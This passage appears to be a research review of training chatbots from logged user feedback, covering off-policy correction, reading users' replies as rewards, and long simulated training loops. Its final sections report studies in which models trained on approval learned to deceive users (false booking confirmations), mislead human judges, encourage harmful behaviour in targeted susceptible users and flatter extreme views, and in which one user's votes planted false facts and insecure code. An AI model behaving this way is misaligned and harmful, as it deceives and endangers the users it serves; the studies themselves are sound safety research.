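Current chatbots usually draw their replies at random, so their logs contain more variety than those of a translation system that always shows its best guess. But the logs often omit the probability of each reply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which trains language models on logged conversations, notes that an exact correction would require the logging model's probabilities, which its logs lack. A company that has kept the old model and its settings can recompute these probabilities, but outside researchers usually cannot.

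The correction is more practical when the system chooses from a short list. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates only a health coach's choice of tool and style, not its wording. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate the missing propensities and capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and learn which prompt to give it for each user. Their method shares each click among prompts that lead to similar sentences. This keeps the importance weights small and lets the method learn about a prompt that isn't in the log, as long as the log includes one that leads to similar sentences. In tests on generated film descriptions, the method's advantage was greatest when there were many prompts to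 choose from.

Even with a short list, a little randomness may not be enough. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) considers a bot that chooses among 20 actions and picks one at random 10% of the time. Each unfavoured action has a propensity of 0.5%, so its weight can be as high as 200. For a new policy that agrees with the old one half the time and otherwise acts at random, a log of 100,000 interactions is worth only about 1,000. The researchers recommend randomising among plausible actions instead, which produces more useful data and avoids giving users absurd responses.

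Other parts of a product can also remove alternatives from a log. Code editors often have a filter that hides suggestions the programmer is unlikely to accept. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), developers have to switch off the existing filters while collecting data to train new ones, or the data will be biased.

Users introduce a different bias when they choose the model themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. The model's average rating then partly reflects who chose it, and collecting more of the same data doesn't remove this bias. They prove that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, combined with replaying each model on stored inputs, is enough to recover how good the models really are. The large log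 can make the estimates more precise but cannot replace the experiment. The proof covers only single replies, because in a longer conversation the user's later messages also affect what the model produces.

Facebook collects comparisons of alternative texts as part of its normal business, because advertisers often run several texts for the same advertisement with the same image and target audience. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) paired these texts and treated the one with the higher click rate as the winner. Each click rate typically combined the reactions of thousands of people, whereas most eBay titles had a single rating. A reward estimator trained on these pairs was better at ordering similar texts than one trained to predict click rates directly. Click rates also depend on the product and the picture,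 which are the same within a pair. The comparisons are not fully controlled, however, because Meta's delivery system favours texts that perform well and may show them to different people. The researchers used the estimator to train a language model that writes advertisements, with a penalty for length because the model otherwise tended to write too much. They then compared the model with its predecessor in a live test.

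## Learning from users' replies in ordinary chats

Few chatbot users press a rating button or leave an emoji reaction, but many show what they thought of an answer in their next message by complaining, rephrasing the question or saying thank you. Like the eBay shoppers who typed search queries, they have a reason to write clearly because they want a better result.

Most research on such replies uses two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with 25 chatbots, and many of these conversations come from a website where people test models. WildChat contains over a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs.

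### How common the replies are, and how well programs read them

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted replies into five types. The user may:

- repeat or rephrase the request
- point out an error and say how to fix it
- point out an error without saying how to fix it
- ask for something that the answer should have included
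- praise or thank the chatbot

They treated the first four as negative. They labelled 223 LMSYS conversations by hand, and 77 contained at least one such reply. Only 9 of the 101 replies they found were positive, probably because users can get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but gain nothing by thanking it.

Later studies used language models to label WildChat and reached very different totals. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted conversations, while *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted single messages.

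| Study | Unit | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Conversations with at least one such reply | 9% | 4% |
| Peng and colleagues | Messages after the first | 17% | 1% |
| Jin and colleagues | Messages after the first | 43% | 2% |

Much of the variation between the studies' results comes from how they define feedback. Jin and colleagues counted every repeated or refined request as a second attempt, whereas Peng and colleagues called a message neutral unless the evidence was strong. The same message can even count as negative under one definition and positive under another. If a user asks for more detail on step 2, Don-Yehiya and colleagues might count this as a mild complaint about a missing detail, and Peng and colleagues as a sign of interest. The studies agree that praise is rare, so a learner that uses only praised answers discards most of the feedback.

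Language models also miss or misread many replies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the open model Mixtral, which marked 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 of them matched the 101 that a person had found. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested GPT-4o-mini on conversations in which they had labelled every user message after the first. About 61% of the messages it marked were feedback, but it found only 36% of all the feedback. GPT-4o did better for Shi and colleagues, agreeing with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction). Confusing praise with complaint seems to be less of a problem, since Mixtral never did so in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test.

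### Turning replies into ratings

The simplest way to use a reply is to treat it as a thumbs up or thumbs down for the answer before it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 174,000 replies from LMSYS and trained Mistral-7B, a language model with no previous chat training, to imitate some 8,400 praised answers. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 78% of cases. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of the gain came from copying another system, as at eBay. Two reward estimators used as judges measured a somewhat larger benefit from the praise, of 4 and 6 points. Adding the answers that users had called wrong, with KTO, raised the GPT-4 figure to 79%.

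Peng and colleagues used a finer scale. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, to sort WildChat replies into five levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, then dropped the neutral level. They trained a reward estimator on the remaining 186,000 answers, which had ratings from 1 to 4. For each answer, the estimator predicts the probabilities that the rating exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and the score is one plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. This uses the order of the levels without assuming they are equally far apart.

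The version with 8 billion parameters chose the better answer in 69.7% of the hardest cases in RM-Bench, a test in which style can mislead the estimator. The best of eight conventional estimators trained on preference pairs scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, however, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best of the eight. Training it required no paid annotators, but gpt-oss-120b's preferences among answers may have influenced its interpretation of ambiguous replies.

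Some users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find such cases and correct about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. A smaller version of the estimator preferred justified refusals 29% of the time without this correction and 90% with it. However, the correction also reduced the share of harmless requests for which the estimator preferred the helpful answer, from 97% to 72%. A few hundred labels can thus change an estimator a great deal if they all favor the same kind of response to the same kind of request.

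### WildFeedback: comparisons built from complaints

A complaint about one answer doesn't provide a second answer to compare it with, so Shi and colleagues had a model write one. *WildFeedback*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, describes these steps:

1. GPT-4o finds replies that express satisfaction or dissatisfaction, using nine criteria for each.
2. It summarises what the user wanted, for example short and direct answers.
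3. It answers the same request again with this summary, and a reminder to be safe, in its instructions.
4. The new answer becomes the winner of a comparison, and the answer that drew the complaint becomes the loser.

This produced 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the small model being trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Small models followed the summaries less reliably, so GPT-4o discarded pairs in which the answer meant to be preferred did not suit the user better.

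The researchers trained three small models on these pairs, first with full supervision on the winners and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on requests from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4 rather than users. The table shows win rates (%) on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. The rates are corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

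| Training data | Phi 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.3 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o's answers, no user feedback | 32.5 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o's answers, guided by complaints | 34.9 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| The model's own answers, no user feedback | 27.2 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
| The model's own answers, guided by complaints | 29.0 | 30.1 | 42.6 |

Phi 3 gained 10.6 points from training on answers that GPT-4o wrote using users' complaints, but it gained 8.2 points without any user feedback. For Qwen 2, GPT-4o's answers worked slightly better without the complaints. In the other four comparisons, using the complaints gave better results, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Even these differences may not be due to what users said, because the two datasets also contain different requests, and WildChat's come from real conversations.

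The benefit was clearer on 540 held-out WildChat requests that had drawn complaints. GPT-4o preferred the Llama 3 model trained on WildFeedback to the one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of cases and the reverse in 38.8%. When GPT-4o also saw a summary of what the user had wanted, it preferred the WildFeedback model in 50.8% of cases. But such pairs are hard to judge. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 63% of the time.

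### What the reply adds to a rewrite

Jin and colleagues ran the comparison that WildFeedback lacked, rewriting answers to the same kind of request with and without the user's reply. They call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they went on to train. Llama then revised its own answers using the users' replies, so no stronger model wrote any of the training text. They paired each revised answer with its original for DPO. The users had been reacting to ChatGPT's answers, so some of their replies fit Llama's answers less well.

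Their other method also works for requests where the user didn't reply to the answer. A language model summarises each user's preferences from past conversations. Llama then writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward estimator uses the summary to pick the best and worst as a DPO pair.

The first results column below shows how often OpenAI's o3 model preferred an answer over ChatGPT's original, given what o3 could infer about the user. The requests came from 100 users' later conversations.

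| Training | Users' later requests | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Answers rewritten from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten using the reply | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward estimator without the user summary | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward estimator with the user summary | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Rewriting with the reply gained 19.5 points on the users' later requests, compared with 13.8 without it. The reply therefore contributed about 30% of the gain on those requests, and almost nothing on the two standard benchmarks. The user summaries had a similar effect, adding 3.4 points on the users' requests and at most one point elsewhere. Both results are to be expected if replies mainly contain information about what particular people want.

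The rewriting method also depended heavily on the reward estimator, which discarded every rewrite that scored lower than the original and helped to filter out poor requests. Without this filtering, training on rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the users' requests. The estimator was trained on other preference data, so part of the apparent benefit of free feedback came from previously collected judgments.

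Ten recruited people also compared answers, and they preferred the two trained models' answers to the starting model's in 73% and 74% of cases. Variety among users helped too, as conversations from 1,268 people produced a better model than a similar amount of data from ten people.

### The objection that replies are too noisy

Liu and colleagues accept that replies reveal a good deal about users but doubt that the replies make good training data. Praise can be misleading, because users can be polite about a failure, and some thank a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused. On LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones, and many were attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules.

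The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini answered each request twice, once from the request alone and once with the original answer and the user's complaint included. The researchers then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations for each condition. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. The table shows the results for WildChat.

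| Training answers from GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

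Using the complaint helped on short questions and hurt on complex ones. It lowered Mistral's WildBench score by 20 points compared with answering the same requests from scratch. The pattern was similar but weaker on the LMSYS data, where only Vicuna clearly gained on MT-Bench and both models lost less on WildBench. Most of Mistral's large improvement over its starting point came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, whether or not the complaint was used.

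Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and later add that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is then right for that user, but training the model to give one in response to the original request teaches it to leave out meat for everyone.

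That example comes from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which defends the use of replies. A language model judged that only 48% of the complaints they extracted applied to everyone who might ask the same question. They argue that the rest of the problem comes largely from how researchers measure success. Liu and colleagues had used a reward estimator to compare the two kinds of rewritten answer, and on LMSYS it preferred the one that used the complaint in only 19% of comparisons. When the estimator was given the complaint, this rose to 48%.

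To test the evaluation itself, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in 2,000 good answers, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account. Two models then revised the answers with and without simulated feedback explaining how to fix the error. Gemini-3-Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. But when a stronger Gemini model judged Gemini-3-Flash's two revisions against each other, it more often chose the one written without feedback. Even when only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. Revisions written without feedback tended to change the style more, and the judge favored those changes.

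On real complaints, Gemini-3-Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases when it was given the feedback and 70% when it was not. This result is weaker evidence because the test was whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favours a model that was given the complaint. The automatic verdicts also agreed poorly with a human check (kappa = 0.24).

The study shows that a judge who doesn't know what the user wanted can undervalue a useful correction. Much of the objection remains, because the study did not train any models on the feedback. Judge bias also doesn't easily explain why the same training helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench, since GPT-4 scored both.

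### The next message as a reward for every token

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, make use of a chatbot's frequent ability to correct itself after reading a complaint. They show the model the user's next message, have it recompute the probability of each token in its earlier answer, and reward the tokens that have become more probable. This method avoids classifying replies or rewriting answers. It is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions made with extra information.

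Let x be the conversation up to the answer, y the answer and o the user's next message. The reward for token t is

log p(yₜ | x, o, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer "YES" or "NO". The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the objection leaves the probability of "YES" at 0.9 but lowers the comma's from 0.6 to 0.03 (the numbers are invented). The reward is then 0 for "YES" and log(0.03 / 0.6), or −3.0, for the comma. A policy gradient update with these rewards teaches the model to stop after "YES". A thumbs down for the whole answer would also have penalised the correct word.

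In the prompt, the researchers label o as a future message and tell the model to use it as guidance. Without that instruction, the objection could make the extra words more probable, because it would be evidence that the answer had contained them.

When a user asked the model to rewrite an email in a formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Just" received strongly negative rewards. When the next message was an unrelated arithmetic problem, all the rewards were close to zero. Messages that contain no feedback therefore have little effect, and no separate program has to identify them.

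The researchers trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which contain about 50,000 user replies. They used only the original conversations, without GPT-4o's new answers. The table gives scores before and after training. The last two columns show scores on the two parts of the second version of Arena-Hard.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
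| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B, trained on references | 34.3 → 35.2 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, also trained with DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 |

Most of these gains are small, and differences of a point or two on 805 requests may be due to chance. Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B kept about half of its gain on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse on hard prompts.

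The source of the gains is clearer than in the earlier studies. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the log, which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying those answers is unlikely to explain the gains. No stronger model wrote new answers or scored old ones, though GPT-4o had selected the conversations. Pairing each answer with another user's message, in a control like the one at eBay, would measure more directly how much the replies contributed.

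Self-distillation addresses the noise objection for irrelevant or misclassified replies, but not for personal wishes, since a request for a vegan version would still lower the reward for every meat ingredient. This would be an advantage for a model that serves only one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its starting version more than 95% of the time after 200 interactions. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish a reasonable wish from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. The losses on hard prompts resemble what Liu and colleagues found on WildBench, but are much smaller.

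Developers can limit such damage by combining replies with a more reliable signal. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) scores individual steps by a simulated customer's next message and the whole conversation by whether the task was completed. This method did better on average across nine domains than training on task completion alone. The gains came mainly from telecom support, where customers' reactions were informative, and performance fell in some other domains.

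### When a reply is more than weak feedback

A reply of "that's wrong" contains about as much information as a thumbs down, but a reply that states the correction supplies part of a reference answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of a written critique they keep, from the full text down to a single number. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra detail helps when a model revises an answer with a planted error.

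| What the model learns from the user | Errors fixed by Gemini-3-Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, a reply that stated a correction helped three times as much as one that only judged the answer. Methods that use the text of replies may therefore work where ratings of the same answers would not. Of the 101 replies that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found by hand in 2024, 18 pointed out an error and said how to fix it, and 13 only pointed out an error.

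Some users go further and correct the model's output themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the code that programmers had in their editors after accepting, changing or ignoring its suggestions. A language model trimmed this code to the length of a useful suggestion. Training on the result is full supervision, because users supply the reference answers. Over five months, as the team improved its data processing, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The users' code still needs checking, because it may be a temporary workaround.

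## Simulated users over many rounds of training

Most of the studies so far collected judgments of a fixed model and trained on them once. A product that keeps learning from its users is harder to evaluate, because every update changes the outputs that users judge next. If a judge accepts a mistake in one round, the model will make it more often in the next, giving the judge more chances to accept it. Success in one round is therefore weak evidence that training will still work after many rounds.

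Users also change what they ask for in response to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two models both write a usable email for 90% of routine requests. One usually writes excellent emails, so its users go on to bring it difficult requests. The other writes generic emails, and its users stick to routine requests. On the second request, the better model succeeds 72% of the time and the weaker one 83%, even though the better model is at least as good at both routine and difficult requests. A model can therefore raise its score by steering users towards easy requests.

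Running many rounds of training with human users would take months, and the log would often not show whether the model had done the task. Researchers therefore simulate the users, often with language models that follow a script. Simulated users can react to thousands of outputs a day, and researchers can record the true outcome next to each reaction.

### A year of nightly training

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small assistants that work by day and retrain at night. The study had 127 runs, the longest covering 365 simulated days. The language models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone.

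Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products in this version. A day went as follows:

1. The model attempts 30 shopping requests, such as finding men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60.
2. A simulated shopper reacts to each attempt.
3. A judge decides which attempts to accept as lessons.
4. Overnight, the model trains on the new lessons and some recent ones as if they were reference answers. Only a small set of added parameters changes.
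5. The next morning, the model takes a test of 50 requests that never appear in training, scored from 0 to 100.

In the first experiment, the shopper reacted plainly to the outcome, and only the judge differed between conditions. Each condition had five runs, though one of the self-judging runs crashed.

| Judge | What the judge uses | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
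| Stated verdict | The shopper's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the shopper's words | 23.1 |
| No learning | Nothing | 14.2 |

On day 7, the models that judged themselves without feedback averaged 55, not far below the 62 reached with the true outcome. By day 14, every self-judging run had fallen below its day-7 score, a decline that a one-week study would have missed. Kongsilp then followed five runs with self-judging and feedback for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5, while a single run with the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. Three alternative designs for the added parameters, meant to protect earlier learning, did not stop the decline.

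The skill was simply to complete a purchase. Before training, the models bought something on 19% of the test requests and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, they bought something on 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. In runs that "collapsed", the model stopped buying. A little training can teach or destroy such a simple routine, so subtler skills may behave differently.

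### Polite thanks for a failure

Kongsilp next replaced the self-judging model with a separate reader, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that classifies the shopper's reaction without seeing what the assistant did. The reader is frozen, so training the assistant cannot change how it classifies reactions. The reader's first version, trained on a dataset of real chat replies, worked fairly well with the plain shopper, with four of five runs at 34 to 59 on day 14.

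The next experiment made the shoppers more realistic. Some complained or praised the assistant, but others gave vague replies, moved on without comment or gave up politely. With the second version of the reader, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57. On the first night, each of those three runs had trained on one to three failed attempts that the reader had accepted. In one of these attempts, the assistant bought nothing and the shopper left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!", but the reader gave it the top score with 92% confidence.

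The third version of the reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, reluctant acceptance and thanks for the effort do not count, so they give the model no training signal. On recorded reactions, this version mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59% against 70%).

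Four of the five runs with this reader scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the true-outcome runs. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night. The other four later declined too, to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, which was no better than self-judging. The true-outcome runs still averaged 62.

Bad lessons don't explain this fade, because only 2% to 10% of the lessons in those four runs were failures. A shortage of lessons may have contributed, since these runs had only about two a day, compared with 20 in the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone is the cause, because runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains to day 14. But the runs that later faded were also doing well on day 14, so this comparison can't rule scarcity out. Repetition may also have caused the fade. The nightly training reused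 the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so at two a day each lesson stayed in use for about three weeks, compared with about two days in the true-outcome runs. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would test both explanations, but the study did not include such a run.

### Lesson precision

Lesson precision is the share of accepted attempts, or lessons, that really succeeded. Across the 97 WebShop runs that learned from at least one lesson in their first 14 days, Kongsilp found a rank correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures among a run's lessons and its score on day 14. A correlation of −1 would mean that runs with a larger share of failures always scored lower. Without the true-outcome runs, whose lessons included no failures, the correlation was −0.61.

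Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures, and any further lessons it receives will be bad. The correlation also comes mostly from differences between judges, and the true-outcome judge was the only one that didn't give the model a retry after rejecting an attempt. With the other judges, the model got one retry, and a successful retry became both a lesson and a preference pair for DPO.

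The first night allows a cleaner comparison because all runs began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a reader learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never accepted a lesson. These runs learned from at most six attempts on the first night, so one failure could make up most of the training data. A developer starting such a loop would benefit from checking the first lessons by hand.

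### When the customer cannot see the outcome

The WebShop shoppers always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. Kongsilp trained the models on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, with three runs per condition, and also tested them on telecom tasks, which were not used in training.

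Only 20% of the conversations that the third reader accepted had succeeded. In the rest, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights and replied that everything was perfect, although the assistant had not completed the task. The reader correctly judged that the customer was satisfied. A better reader would not have helped, because a user's reaction cannot contain information the user didn't have.

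The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed before and after the 30 days.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (not practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7B, customer's reaction | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6B, customer's reaction | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

Bad lessons most clearly hurt the larger model's airline score. Telecom scores fell even when every lesson was correct, perhaps because about three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks and narrowed what the models could do. The study had no τ²-bench run without learning, and changes of less than about 10 points could be noise.

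Mistaken thanks from simulated users do more harm as a model gets worse. On retail tasks, before any training, the reader accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures. At those rates, if a model completes 18% of its tasks, about 65% of the examples accepted for training are successes. That share falls to 30% if the model completes 5% of its tasks, and to 8% if it completes 1%. If the model gets worse during training, a reader that looks adequate in the first round can therefore supply mostly failures a few rounds later, even if its acceptance rates stay the same.

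People have the same difficulty when they lack the time or information to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers. Training on a reward based on human preferences did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task.

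One remedy is to collect ratings only after the outcome is known or has been simulated. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping adviser on comparisons made by a simulated customer. For one version, the customer judged the advice right after the conversation. For the other, the customer judged it only after learning whether the chosen product met the requirements. They tested both models with 200 people and scored true benefit as −1 for a purchase that lacked a required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

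| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary star rating at the end of the chat would not have distinguished the two models. The remedy requires outcome data that the adviser cannot influence, which was easy to get here because the researchers had a complete table of product features. For a real service, Kongsilp suggests learning from later actions such as returns and cancellations, which are not distorted by politeness but arrive late.

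### Manipulation learned from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied users who reward harmful answers, whereas the users in Kongsilp's study were only polite or uninformed. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play users who scored its replies. In each round, they labeled the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations thumbs up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth thumbs down, trained the model on these labels with KTO, and then collected new conversations with the updated model.

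Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four situations they tested:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted approval for drinking, gambling or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of making it.
- When users were unsure about trying something risky, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
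- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

Williams and colleagues tested the therapy-style chats with only a small share of susceptible users, the ones who reward such answers. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could do this because it received a description of each user along with the message. Averaging over users doesn't prevent such targeting when the model can tell them apart. The trait that separates them doesn't have to be relevant, since targeting also emerged when the groups differed only in their favourite colour.

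The outcome differs when the groups look alike. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a follow-up on training chatbots for user satisfaction, separates two effects that a mixed population may have. Training may change how well a model distinguishes users who are at fault from those who are not, or how readily it endorses users in general. Theory predicts that a learner with no information about a user's type will optimise for an average over the types. Williams and colleagues had seen some of this spillover between groups. When both groups began with identical messages, so that the model could tell them apart only from the later conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

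The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard, one of which was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style chats, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set. Public tests for flattery and toxicity had barely detected that harm, but the model's results on them improved, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

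The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four was clearly best. In the booking service, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. The filter missed this subtler behaviour even though it could see the failed tool calls and had instructions to treat hidden errors as deception. In the therapy-style chats, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

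Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not limited to one small model. It is much less certain how common the behaviour would be in practice, because the researchers designed the users to reward harmful answers and the booking tool to fail every time. They present the results as showing what can happen, not how often. The booking result needs the fewest assumptions about users, because anyone who can't see the error might reward a false confirmation. Flattery, a milder related behaviour, has appeared in released products.

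In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a weaker effect with more ordinary goals. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. In nine of ten cases, content such as misleading sales claims, populist rhetoric or disinformation became more common. Some of the percentage increases are large only because the starting rates were low. The largest, 189%, was a rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts from 1.7% to 4.8%. Disinformation declined in the other model's posts. The study used a single round of training, so it does not show whether the increases would continue.

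### False content planted through votes

Some users may vote dishonestly. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single user with no special access can plant false content in a model that trains on user feedback, just by writing prompts and voting on the replies. In experiments, this made models more likely to treat invented facts and false financial news as true, and to write insecure code. General test scores hardly changed, so a routine check before release would not reveal the problem.

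The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the data. Honest votes mostly concern other subjects and do little to cancel consistent malicious ones, so a large user base offers less protection than it seems to. The attack was much less effective when models answered in their own words than when they chose between two statements. For invented facts and false news, the models' open-ended answers usually still reflected their earlier training unless there were very many malicious votes. Insecure code was an exception and also appeared in open-ended answers.

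Hillel and colleagues call for audits of user feedback, data cleaning before training, and preference-learning methods that are harder to manipulate, but they did not test any defence. Their finding about absolute numbers suggests limiting how many votes from one account can enter a training set, though this would not stop someone with many accounts.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

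All the long runs use scripted users, which differ from people in ways that affect the results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were unusually polite. When the researchers told them to use polite phrases sparingly, 11 of 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, and the assistant's overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%.

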